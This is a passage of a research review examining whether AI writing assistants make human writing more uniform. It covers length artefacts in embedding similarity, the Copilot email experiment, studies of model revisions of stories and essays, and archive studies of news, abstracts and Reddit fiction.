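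An interrupted time series with a break at ChatGPT's release showed an upward shift of 0.0081 in comment similarity among right-wing users in r/AskConservatives and no shift among left-wing users in r/AskALiberal. The average similarity of the right-wing comments still fell, from 0.929 before the release to 0.923 after it. The shift was upward because similarity fell more slowly after the release than before, which left it above Liu's projection of the earlier trend.

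Liu found the same pattern with several other statistical methods and with weekly and daily data. These checks could not reveal a fault in the similarity score, because every method started from the same kind of score.

### How length gets into the score

DeBERTa scores even random comments at about 0.92. Liu and Shu looked for the reason by splitting the average similarity into contributions from different directions in the embedding space. A single direction accounted for 99.9% of the average. The embeddings of nearly all comments point in roughly that direction, whatever their topic, and making a comment longer moves its embedding slightly closer to that direction.

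The reason is averaging. DeBERTa produces a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and Liu averaged these to get one list per comment. In a simplified model, each word's list is the sum of a part that all words share, with squared length $a$, and a part peculiar to that word, with squared length $b$. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, they mostly cancel out in the average, and the cosine between two comments of $k$ words is roughly

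$$\frac{a}{a + b/k}$$

This approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so two long comments can score as nearly identical even if they discuss different things.

To measure the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut them short. The average similarity was 0.968 at 150 words and 0.904 when the same comments were cut to ten words. The writers and topics were the same, yet the gap is eight times the shift that Liu had reported. The simplified model, fitted to the ten-word score, predicts 0.993 at 150 words. The measured score is lower, presumably because words in the same comment share a subject and so cancel out less.

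Other researchers had already found that length affects embeddings. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) describes how embeddings of longer texts cluster in a narrow space. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), Xiao, Li and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of short questions. The model gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a similarity of 0.06. Repeating each question 100 times raised the similarity to 0.42, although repetition adds no meaning.

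Length may matter less than the variety of content that comes with it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, lengthened sentences either by repeating them or by adding random sentences from the same collection. With scientific abstracts, the random additions drew the embeddings together about three times as much as repetition did. A long email about five subjects is therefore probably more affected than an equally long email about one, and no fixed correction per word will suit every collection.

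The size of the effect also depends on the embedding model. In Liu and Shu's truncation test, similarity under BGE fell from 0.612 to 0.452, while under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear pattern. In another collection they studied, mpnet similarity fell as texts grew towards 40 words, so a researcher cannot tell in advance whether the error will raise or lower measured similarity.

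Right-wing comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stabilised. Shorter comments score as less similar under DeBERTa, so similarity fell along with length and levelled off when length did. Liu's straight-line trend did not allow for this, so the levelling-off looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

Liu and Shu reproduced the error in a simulation. It had two groups whose comments came from the same pool, and one group's comments became 30% shorter over two years before levelling off. Nothing happened to either group in December 2022, but the analysis found a statistically significant effect at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa.

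### The length placebo

The most direct test of Liu's finding is a length placebo. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month. This preserves the changes in length but removes all other information about who wrote each comment, when, and on which topic. If the finding still appears in the placebo data, length alone is enough to produce it.

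For right-wing users in r/AskConservatives, the placebo series had a correlation of 0.97 with the original and reproduced 81% of the difference between right and left. A stricter version took every simulated comment from one pool of long comments and cut it to match the lengths of the real comments from each month. It reproduced 78% of the difference.

Liu and Shu then ran the placebo on 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Two of its technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, seemed to show clear homogenisation after ChatGPT's release.

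| Result under DeBERTa | Real texts | Length placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, right-wing shift minus left-wing shift (cosine) | 0.0089 | 0.0072 |
| Super User, jump after ChatGPT (standard deviations) | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| Unix & Linux, jump after ChatGPT (standard deviations) | 1.63 | 2.09 |

On both Stack Exchange sites, the placebo jumped by more than the real answers did. The average text grew from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. On Super User, an increase of only six words accompanied an apparent jump of 1.6 standard deviations. Growth in text length is the more worrying case for workplace research because AI tools often make texts longer.

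### Comparing texts of similar length

For the reanalysis, Liu compared comments only with others of similar length. The corrected measure sorts comments into five length groups, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, and averages the similarity within each:

$$H = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q=1}^{5} \frac{\lVert s_q \rVert^2 - n_q}{n_q(n_q - 1)}$$

Here $n_q$ is the number of comments in length group $q$ that month, and $s_q$ is the sum of their embeddings, each scaled to length one. Each fraction applies the first section's shortcut for between-worker similarity to one length group. Each group always counts for a fifth, so the score does not change just because long comments become rarer. Comment length can still drift within a group, especially the top one, which has no upper limit, but the correction removed most of the problem. With mpnet, which Liu used for the main reanalysis, the correlation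 between the real series and its placebo was only 0.17.

On the corrected measure, the right-wing shift fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13. Most of this drop came from grouping comments by length rather than from switching embedding models. DeBERTa, which had produced the original result, also showed no significant shift once Liu compared comments of similar length.

A common alternative is to subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the resulting vector to length one. This removes the shared direction, but it can also reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu tried it on stories from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received a story idea from an AI model. Under all three embedding models, the AI-assisted stories were more alike than the unaided ones before the correction and less alike after it. The AI-assisted stories lay closer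 to the average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling them magnified the random differences between them.

Measures that avoid embeddings can have the same flaw. Liu originally supported the finding with word entropy, which measures how evenly a text is spread over different words. The spread of entropy across comments narrowed after 2022, and more on the right than on the left. But entropy depends heavily on length, and on the right its spread correlated at 0.98 with the spread of comment lengths. When comments were grouped by length, the spread of entropy narrowed about equally on both sides.

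### Individual authors and other dates

If AI tools had drawn individuals towards a common style, each writer should have moved closer to the rest of the group. Liu tested this by comparing each author's average embedding in a month with the average of everyone else's. The regression compared authors with themselves over time and controlled for the length and number of their comments. After ChatGPT's release, authors in three of the four groups moved slightly away from the others, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. The fourth group, right-wing users in r/AskConservatives, showed no significant change.

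The August version also found no effect among long-standing authors, which Liu took as evidence that AI had changed the community as a whole and not its individual members. But that check used embeddings built differently from those in the main analysis, so the two results were not comparable. Newcomers wrote slightly more alike than established authors, and they wrote 73% of the later comments in r/AskConservatives. But newcomers wrote more alike on both the left and the right, so this cannot explain a difference between the two sides.

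The August version already contained another warning sign. Liu had re-estimated the shift on daily data, treating each of 2,377 dates in turn as the break. ChatGPT's release date did not stand out, as just over half of the dates (1,194) gave a larger estimate. The ranking also implies that the daily estimate for ChatGPT's release was negative, since GPT-4's release ranked higher with an estimate of −0.0029.

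Liu had interpreted this as a sign that AI's influence had built up gradually, and supported that interpretation with an index that rose with each of seven major model releases. But any index that only goes up will correlate with any other steady trend. In the reanalysis, the index did no better than similar indexes that rose on random dates. Liu now argues that trying other dates should be the main test when only one series is affected, because it shows how large an estimate the data produce when nothing in particular has happened.

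### How strong the null result is

The corrected analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a shift on the right of 0.49 standard deviations, about half the size of the original claim. So it is good evidence against an effect as large as the one Liu first reported, but it could have missed a much smaller one. The evidence on whether the right changed more than the left is far weaker, because that comparison combines two noisy series with separate trends and could reliably detect only a difference of 3.5 standard deviations or more.

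The result also depends on where the data start. If the series begins in 2021 instead of 2019, the right-wing shift becomes statistically significant again, though not after a correction for the number of tests. The only shift that remains significant after that correction is among left-wing users in r/AskConservatives, which is the opposite of the original claim. Even this could be a false positive, because in Liu and Shu's simulations, this kind of time-series test found a significant effect 10 to 15% of the time when there was none, instead of the nominal 5%.

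Liu also had no record of who used AI. If only a small share of users did, their writing could have changed a great deal with little effect on the average. The study is therefore a poor guide to a workplace where most employees have an assistant built into their email program.

### The two camps converged before ChatGPT

The reanalysis did find one large convergence, between left-wing and right-wing comments. Liu measured it with the squared-distance formula from the previous section. Between 2019 and 2022 it shrank by almost nine tenths in r/AskConservatives (from 0.0145 to 0.0018) and by just over two thirds in r/AskALiberal (from 0.0080 to 0.0025). After ChatGPT's release, the distance stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal.

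Length does not explain the convergence. Liu compared comments within length groups, and the placebo distances never exceeded 0.001. Liu and Shu also trained a program to guess the writer's camp from a comment. Its score in r/AskConservatives fell from 0.69 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Liu does not know why the camps converged. A study that compared only 2019 with 2025 would have found a real convergence and could easily have attributed it to AI.

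### Checks for workplace studies

A comparison group does not solve the length problem in a workplace study if the AI tool changes how much people write. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied a writing tool on the petition site Change.org. The tool reached users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it reached users in Australia. Using difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that it added 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, from 0.240. Since the tool caused the extra length, the similarity estimate includes any effect of length.

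Some of that rise is probably real, because the researchers estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions by people with access to it. Liu and Shu still count the study among those exposed to the length problem. They reviewed 31 studies of homogenisation and found that none of the 12 comparing different periods had clearly adjusted its similarity scores for length.

Length may also have inflated similarity scores for work emails. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), an experiment on answering emails on a phone, replies were 77% longer when an AI model could draft the whole message, and similarity between them rose by 0.17. When the model suggested individual sentences, replies were 27% longer and similarity rose by 0.09. The model's phrasing may have made the replies more alike, but their length may also have raised the scores.

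A length placebo could help separate real convergence from the effect of text length. It needs no new embeddings, and researchers could apply it to existing results such as the rise from 0.55 to 0.61 in the support chats. But the replacement texts should come from before the tool arrived. Liu and Shu drew theirs from the whole period, which is reasonable if few people used AI. In a firm where a model now writes most long emails, the replacements would probably be AI-written too, and researchers would wrongly attribute some of the real convergence to length.

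Comparing only texts of similar length has a related weakness. Before the tool, a 200-word email usually came from someone with a lot to explain, but afterwards it may come from someone who typed one line and let the model expand it. The two emails had different purposes, so part of the difference between them comes from what people were writing about. Where possible, researchers should compare replies to the same request as well as texts of the same length.

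Text length can also distort measures of distance to the model. If a model answers in 150 words and employees used to answer in 40, longer replies may score as closer to the model's even if the employees have not adopted any of its phrasing. Length also affects measures based on counting words, because two long emails are more likely to share a distinctive word than two short ones. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting several weakly correlated measures, including how far a compression program can shrink the texts and how often long phrases recur. Neither of these depends on an embedding model, but both should go through the same length checks.

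Shared topics can also look like a shared style. Liu and Shu found that at the time of 30 major political events, comments from different discussion threads became more alike for a week or two, while comments within the same thread did not. People were discussing the same news, but apparently not writing more alike. If an event like this happened just as a firm introduced an AI tool, researchers would attribute its effect to the tool. They can test for this by assigning false adoption dates to employees who never received the tool and checking how often an effect appears anyway.

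## Emails and essays drafted or revised by a model

Gmail and Microsoft Outlook can write a message from a short prompt or change the tone of one the worker has already written. Email is therefore an obvious place to look for convergence, but a large field experiment on such a tool recorded only how long people spent on email, not what they wrote. The evidence on style comes from smaller studies in which a model revises existing texts or people write with its help.

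### The Copilot experiment

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. The experiment covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, mostly early- to mid-career staff such as analysts and project managers. Starting between September 2023 and April 2024, each firm gave Copilot to a random half of its participants and agreed not to change the assignment for six months.

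In Outlook, Copilot could summarise long threads, pick out messages that needed a reply, answer questions about old emails and draft new ones. Its use was optional. Workers with access used some part of Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, ranging from 6% at one firm to 75% at another.

Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving is 3.6 hours, or 31%. The researchers calculated the 3.6-hour figure by attributing the whole difference between the two randomly assigned groups to these regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved some time. The 1.3-hour figure does not depend on this assumption.

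The time saved on email may have little to do with writing. The data came from Microsoft's automatic logs of what users do in its software. For email, these recorded when workers opened messages, how many threads they replied to and how quickly. A block of email time began when a worker opened a message and ended after 15 minutes without opening another. Workers with Copilot opened about 7 fewer emails a week, out of 158, perhaps because they read summaries instead, but they replied to about as many threads as before. The results do not distinguish between replies drafted by Copilot and those workers typed themselves.

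To protect privacy, Dillon and colleagues had no access to the content of anyone's work, so their experiment cannot show whether emails became more alike.

The random assignment of Copilot would have solved several of the problems that affect other studies. A firm could calculate similarity scores on its own servers, then compare pairs of workers who both had Copilot with pairs who both lacked it. Busy seasons and new projects would affect both sets of pairs equally. The comparison would still need a check for text length, and some workers without Copilot were probably using ChatGPT. It would also reveal little about what happens when a whole team adopts the tool, because the typical participant had only one close colleague with access.

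### Which way a revision moves a text

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) studied how a model changes people's style by giving it 300 personal stories that people had produced without help. The stories averaged 244 words, about the length of a fairly long email, and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people telling their life stories aloud.

Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each revised every story once with each of three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third only to rewrite it.

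The study tracked 13 features that researchers use to describe style or identify authors. When asked simply to improve the story, all three models moved each feature's average in the same direction. The table shows some of the changes, averaged over the models.

| Feature | Change after revision |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary within a story | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
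| Average word length | +9% |
| Function words ("the", "of", "and") | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The percentage is so large because dashes were rare at first, but the share of stories with at least one dash still rose from 26% to 72%. The fall in function words is small but important, because people choose these words without much thought and use them at fairly steady rates, which makes them among the best clues to who wrote a text.

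In one of the transcripts, a health insurer's chief actuary says, "We have to make projections on what healthcare costs are gonna be". Gemini, asked only to rewrite the passage, described a role that "requires accurately forecasting healthcare costs". The new version is clear and professional, but it reads like generic company text.

GPT-5.4 shifted the stories by an average of 0.60 standard deviations across the 13 features, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. The word "improve" did not cause the shifts, since the plain request for a rewrite produced ones of about the same size.

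Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76. The request reduced what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the increase in word length and emotion words by about 55%, but it cut the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%. Contractions were an exception and returned to about their original level.

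Van Nuenen tested for homogenisation by comparing the variance of 58 features before and after revision, since a shift in the average alone could leave the stories as different from one another as before. Claude reduced the variance of 78% of the features, with a median reduction of 26%. Gemini reduced it for 74% and GPT-5.4 for 60%. The narrowing looks more modest when all the features are combined, with Claude's rewrites lying 9% closer to their common centre than the originals did. Sourati and colleagues also found in their polishing experiment that revision reduced the variance in writing complexity.

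This narrowing happened even though the vocabulary within each story became more varied. Replacing a writer's repeated "nice" with "pleasant", "delightful" and "charming" makes that story's vocabulary richer. But a model that does this for everyone who overuses a favourite word also removes a difference between the writers.

Claude's rewrites became even more uniform when the prompt asked it to preserve the author's voice. The variance then fell for 95% of the features, by a median of 34%. The other two models showed little or no such effect. Van Nuenen speculates that the instruction draws the model's attention to voice, which it then normalises. In one example, a narrator had written about wanting to keep people happy, "including strangers", and Claude expanded this to "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." This suggests a simpler explanation, that Claude responds to any request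 for voice with the same literary manner, which would make different authors sound alike.

The study also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original by style alone. For each rewrite, the program picked the closest of the 300 originals on measures of word length and letter patterns. It was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time.

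These figures could be low even if the writers' differences survived. If a model lengthened everyone's words by the same amount, the stories would still differ from one another exactly as before, but each rewrite would now resemble the original of another author who used longer words, so the program would pick the wrong one. The test therefore partly measures how far the model shifted the texts, which would explain why GPT-5.4, with the smallest shifts, did best. Subtracting the average shift before matching would better show how much individuality survived. It would also help to know how often the program could match a human editor's revisions to the originals.

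van Nuenen also argues that the models pull texts towards a common level of formality from both sides. GPT-5.4 removed contractions from the spoken transcripts and added a few to the written recollections, which had fewer to begin with. However, it also added contractions to the Reddit posts, which had the most of all, so this example does not support the argument well.

### Grammar edits and changes of meaning

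Someone who wants to keep their own voice might ask a model to correct only the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with the 86 student essays about self-driving cars described in the first section. They gave three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) instructions ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the whole essay, with and without the human expert's comments.

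One study concludes that models significantly change an essay's meaning even when asked for minimal or grammar-only edits. The evidence for minimal edits is weaker than this suggests, because the prompt, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", limited the essay's length but not the number of changes. Claude changed more words under this prompt than when asked simply to revise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original was 0.57 for the "minimal" edit and 0.48 for the general revision, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the students' own revisions.

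The request for grammar corrections was narrow and had a much smaller effect. The table shows how far two of the models moved the essays in embedding space when revising without the expert's comments.

| Model | "Minimal" edit | Grammar only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.240 | 0.051 |

Grammar edits moved the essays between a tenth and a fifth as far as the "minimal" ones. Under a second embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays roughly three times as far when the expert's comments were added. This is not surprising, because the comments suggested larger revisions while the instructions asked the model to correct only the grammar. Asking only for grammar corrections seems to be a fairly effective way to keep a text close to the original.

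Individual edits can make important changes even when the average shift is small. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of grammar edits that altered an essay's claims. At work, changing "we should finish by Friday" to "we will finish by Friday" barely changes the text's embedding, but it commits the writer to a promise they did not intend.

The models' general revisions made the essays more alike in both style and argument. Pronouns fell by 40 to 60%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Essays that had expressed different opinions on self-driving cars also moved towards supporting them.

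In one experiment, about 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with a language model and some without. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were 69% more likely to stay neutral, and they clustered tightly in embedding space. These writers felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without the model. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those written without it.

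Participants decided for themselves how much to rely on the model, so the comparison between heavy and light users is not randomised. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more inclined to let the model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The result still suggests that how people use a model matters, not just whether they have access to one.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found differences in professional writing, using reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. A detection program attributed 21% of the 75,000 reviews to a language model. The researchers then compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one human-written and one AI-written review. The AI-written reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility and on whether a method would work at larger scale. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against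 4.13. The researchers describe this gap as a full point in the abstract, which does not match these averages. Subject matter cannot explain the differences because both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who have a model write their reviews may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

### Why rewriting gives an upper bound

Experiments that use a model to rewrite stories treat every edit as if the writer had accepted it. At work, people restore a phrase they liked or write a quick note to a colleague without the model, so their emails will usually change less than the stories did.

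Uneven adoption matters too, and it can even make a group's writing more varied. Suppose a share $a$ of workers accept a model's revisions in full and the rest never use it. Take a single feature, such as word length, and let its variance be 1 before the model arrives. Among the users, revision reduces the variance to $v$ and moves the average by $d$ standard deviations. If the users are otherwise like everyone else, the variance for the whole group is

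$$V = (1-a) + a\,v + a(1-a)\,d^2$$

The last term is the gap between users and non-users. With $v = 0.74$, the median for Claude's rewrites, and $d = 1$, full adoption reduces the variance from 1 to 0.74. But if only half of the workers use the model, the variance rises to 1.12. It falls below its starting value only when more than 74% of workers use the model. A firm that measures its emails halfway through a rollout could therefore find more diversity and wrongly conclude that the tool does not homogenise writing.

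Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested how much of a model's text people keep. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story. In the other, which is closer to office work, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. A random half of the participants in each experiment had to consult GPT-5 mini at least once and could do so as often as they liked.

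Most participants who had access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). These drafts were very similar, and the stories often opened with phrases like "I woke up". Participants rarely submitted the drafts unchanged, and their final texts were much more varied. But on most embedding measures, the AI-assisted texts were still more alike than texts written without the model.

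Jo and Raghavan also tested incentives, offering some participants a bonus for being more original than others and the rest a bonus for meeting a quality standard. Among people using the model, the originality bonus made pitches more varied. The effect on stories was in the same direction but not statistically significant. People with this bonus kept consulting the model but copied less of its text. Workers get no reward for originality in most office emails, so they probably have less reason to rewrite a draft than these participants did.

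People with more experience of AI tools relied more on the model's suggestions, and their texts were more alike. This is only a correlation, but it fits the support agents' tendency to follow more suggestions over time. If workers edit less as they get used to a tool, their writing could move closer to the upper bound.

The upper bound does not cover emails that a model drafts from a short request. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested how far such drafts influence workplace emails. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to each write three emails to an imagined boss in their native language: one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. The employees wrote the first email alone. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft, which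 they were free to edit or ignore. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic.

The researchers scored each email by the number of words and phrases per 100 words that made it indirect or softened a request. Without AI, the Japanese participants scored higher than the Americans. With AI, both groups moved towards the style of whichever draft they received. Japanese participants changed most when the draft was direct, and Americans changed most when it was apologetic. In one apologetic draft, an employee asking for leave writes "I humbly ask for your permission", which few Americans would say to their boss.

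Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. Part of this effect is arithmetic. If all writers move halfway towards a draft, those who start furthest from it move the most, even though all are equally easy to influence. Comparing the share of the gap that each group closed would be more informative.

The experiment probably also overstates the effect of ordinary email tools. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast in style, and everyone with the same task and type of draft saw the same text. Real drafts vary with the prompt and adapt somewhat to its language. All three models the researchers tried wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese. But the main result is hard to dismiss, because the two kinds of draft pushed people in opposite directions, which practice or tiredness after the first email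 could not have done.

### An assistant that learns a person's preferences

If standard drafts pull everyone towards the same style, drafts based on each person's preferences might avoid this. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that tries to learn these preferences. Before it writes a draft, the user answers questions about the situation, such as how well they know the recipient and which of them has more power. The user can save these answers and reuse them for similar emails. The assistant also records edits the user makes and the reasons for them, and later offers the same kind of change as a one-click fix.

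This addresses a complaint from an earlier study by the same team. One participant said that language models always open emails with "I hope this message finds you well", and that they always had to replace it with their own greeting. With an ordinary chat program, the participant would have to make that change every time or remember to include their greeting in the prompt.

The evaluation had 16 participants aged 23 to 32, mostly students and people early in their careers. Each wrote a difficult email with Google's Gemini chatbot and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail, which ran on the same Gemini model. The emails dealt with situations such as turning down a friend's request.

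Participants rated PersonaMail's first drafts at 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the chatbot's. After revision, the scores were 6.94 and 6.12. The first email took longer with PersonaMail, about 18 minutes compared with 15, because participants had many questions to answer. Later emails took 9 minutes because participants could reuse their answers and fixes. They rated the mental workload at 3.91 out of 10 with PersonaMail and 5.18 with the chatbot.

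None of these results show whether the assistant preserved anyone's voice. Yao and colleagues did not compare the emails with the participants' unaided writing, so they could not measure how each person's writing changed. They also did not measure how similar different participants' emails were. The participants rated the quality of their own emails, but people can be happy with a text that does not sound like them, as the heavy users in the essay experiment were.

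The improvement in quality and speed is also uncertain, because everyone used the chatbot first and had already practised on one difficult email before trying PersonaMail. The researchers chose this order because PersonaMail's questions might have taught people to write better prompts for the chatbot. The later emails were also deliberately more alike than those in a normal inbox, which suits a tool that reuses earlier answers.

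Learning from people's edits might preserve less individuality than it seems. The saved fixes included "remove the pleasantries", "don't be so sappy" and "don't be too humble". These correct the model's habits, and many people may dislike the same ones. If everyone removes the same pleasantries, their emails will be less like the model's default style but just as similar to each other.

A proper test of personalisation would start with a sample of each person's emails from before they used any AI tool. The same people would then answer similar requests alone, with a standard assistant and with a personalised one, in random order. If personalisation works, emails written with the personalised assistant should resemble the writer's old emails more than those written with the standard assistant do. They should also be no more alike across writers than the emails people wrote alone.

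## News articles, stories and research papers since ChatGPT

Researchers can rarely read a firm's old emails, but public archives hold news articles and research papers from years before ChatGPT. Sourati and colleagues used such archives in a study of more than 880,000 texts, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published on 25 August 2026. One part tracks how much texts differed from one another from 2018 onwards. In the other parts, the researchers polish older texts with language models and examine what the polishing removes.

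### Measuring variety over time

The observational part of Sourati and colleagues' study uses three archives. They collected 80,238 abstracts on language processing and computer vision from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before journals publish them. They also collected 379,583 articles by 19,584 contributors to Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States, and 318,490 short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The abstracts and stories run from January 2018 to November 2024, but the news articles stop in November 2023.

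For each text, the researchers calculated five measures of complexity:

- the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same
- the entropy of its vocabulary, meaning how evenly it spreads over different words
- the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words
- the number of words that occur only once
- the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject

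They then calculated the variance of each measure across each month's texts and averaged the five variances. A low average means that the month's texts were similarly complex. The first four measures also depend on text length, as Liu found with entropy on Reddit, and the researchers' model doesn't control for length. Part of any fall in variance could therefore come from texts becoming more similar in length.

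To estimate AI use, the researchers ran the texts through Binoculars, a program that flags writing that is unusually easy for a language model to predict. In earlier tests it caught over 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged under 1% of human ones. Its accuracy on mixed texts is unknown, so it may miss many abstracts that a person drafted and a model polished.

A regression tests whether the variance jumped or changed slope when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Granger test checks whether the AI share in earlier months helps forecast the variance beyond what the variance's own history predicts.

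| | arXiv abstracts | Patch news | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope before the release | −0.0008 | +0.0003 | −0.0002 (not significant) |
| Jump at the release | −0.04 (not significant) | −1.41 | +0.42 (not significant) |
| Change in slope afterwards | −0.0014 | −0.0022 | −0.0021 |
| Does earlier AI use help predict variance? | Yes (p = 0.036) | No (p = 0.114) | Yes (p = 0.002) |

The paper gives the unit of time as a month, but the standard errors imply a day. If so, the slopes are substantial. On arXiv, the variance fell by about 0.3 per year before ChatGPT's release and 0.8 per year after it, presumably in standard deviations of the series.

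Abstracts were already becoming more alike in complexity before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain that earlier change. If the trend was already speeding up for other reasons, the regression would show a change of slope in late 2022 even without ChatGPT.

Patch is the only archive with a sudden drop. Few local reporters could have changed how they work within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so I would look first for another cause, such as a change in which articles Patch published.

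 The later decline rests on only twelve months of data and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

At Patch, the researchers found no significant link between AI use and variance. They suggest that editorial standards limited AI's influence, although they had chosen Patch partly because its articles are less regulated than those of larger outlets. A simpler explanation is that the test could have detected only a very strong link, because it used the AI share from each of the previous 20 months, which left only eight degrees of freedom.

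The Reddit test also used 20 months of history, so it had to estimate 41 coefficients from about 60 months of data. The researchers attribute the long delay to Reddit users adopting AI gradually. But slow adoption would delay both the rise in the AI share and the fall in variance, so it would not explain a lag between them. If AI-written stories resemble one another, they should lower the variance in the month they appear. A long delay would make more sense if people were slowly picking up a style from the AI text they read. The test also shows only that AI use helps predict the variance, not that more AI use predicts lower variance.

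Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary of the study, wrongly describes the result as a reduction in the complexity of language. Average complexity rose, and the spread around the average fell. The rise may explain some of the narrowing. The share of distinct words in a text cannot exceed 100%, so texts that already had a high share had less room to increase it.

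### Polishing old texts

Sourati and colleagues avoided most of these problems in an experiment where models polished older abstracts and Reddit stories. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 either rephrased each text or rewrote it with the best syntax and grammar. The meaning largely survived, judging by the high similarity between originals and rewrites. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated them 2.97 out of 3 for similarity of content.

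The table shows how much the variance of complexity changed, calculated from the rounded variances in the paper.

| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The paper's headline range of 21 to 50% fits most of these results, but Llama 3's grammar rewrites made the abstracts more varied. That increase is reliable by one of the paper's two statistical checks but narrowly fails the other.

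The wording of the prompt made little difference for the Reddit stories. The researchers tried twelve prompts with GPT-3.5, including requests for clarity, fluency and a formal tone, and the variance fell by 18 to 45%. The "academic" prompt greatly changed the style of one story, in which a narrator tied to a chair could still twist from side to side. GPT-3.5 rewrote this as "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

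Results for other kinds of text were less consistent. All three models made speeches from the US Congress more uniform, by 23 to 58%. But GPT-3.5 did not narrow the variance of student essays when it rephrased them or corrected their grammar, and several prompts made Facebook posts slightly more varied. The appendix describes the narrowing as a systematic property of rewriting by language models, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

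### Guessing an author's traits

People's writing contains hints about who they are. Extraverts tend to use more social words, for example, and older people write differently from younger ones. To find out whether these hints survive polishing, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits they knew from other sources. They had personality scores for 2,348 students who wrote essays, moral values for Facebook users, and empathy scores for 57 online workers who responded to news stories. For 710 members of Congress, they knew age, gender and party.

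The researchers trained programs to guess each trait from the original texts, then ran the same programs on the polished versions. The table gives the average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect guessing. The last column shows how much of the programs' advantage over random guessing disappeared.

| Trait | Original | Polished | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
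| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The paper reports an average fall of 6 percentage points. The programs were not much better than chance to begin with, and for most traits they lost between a third and a half of their advantage over chance.

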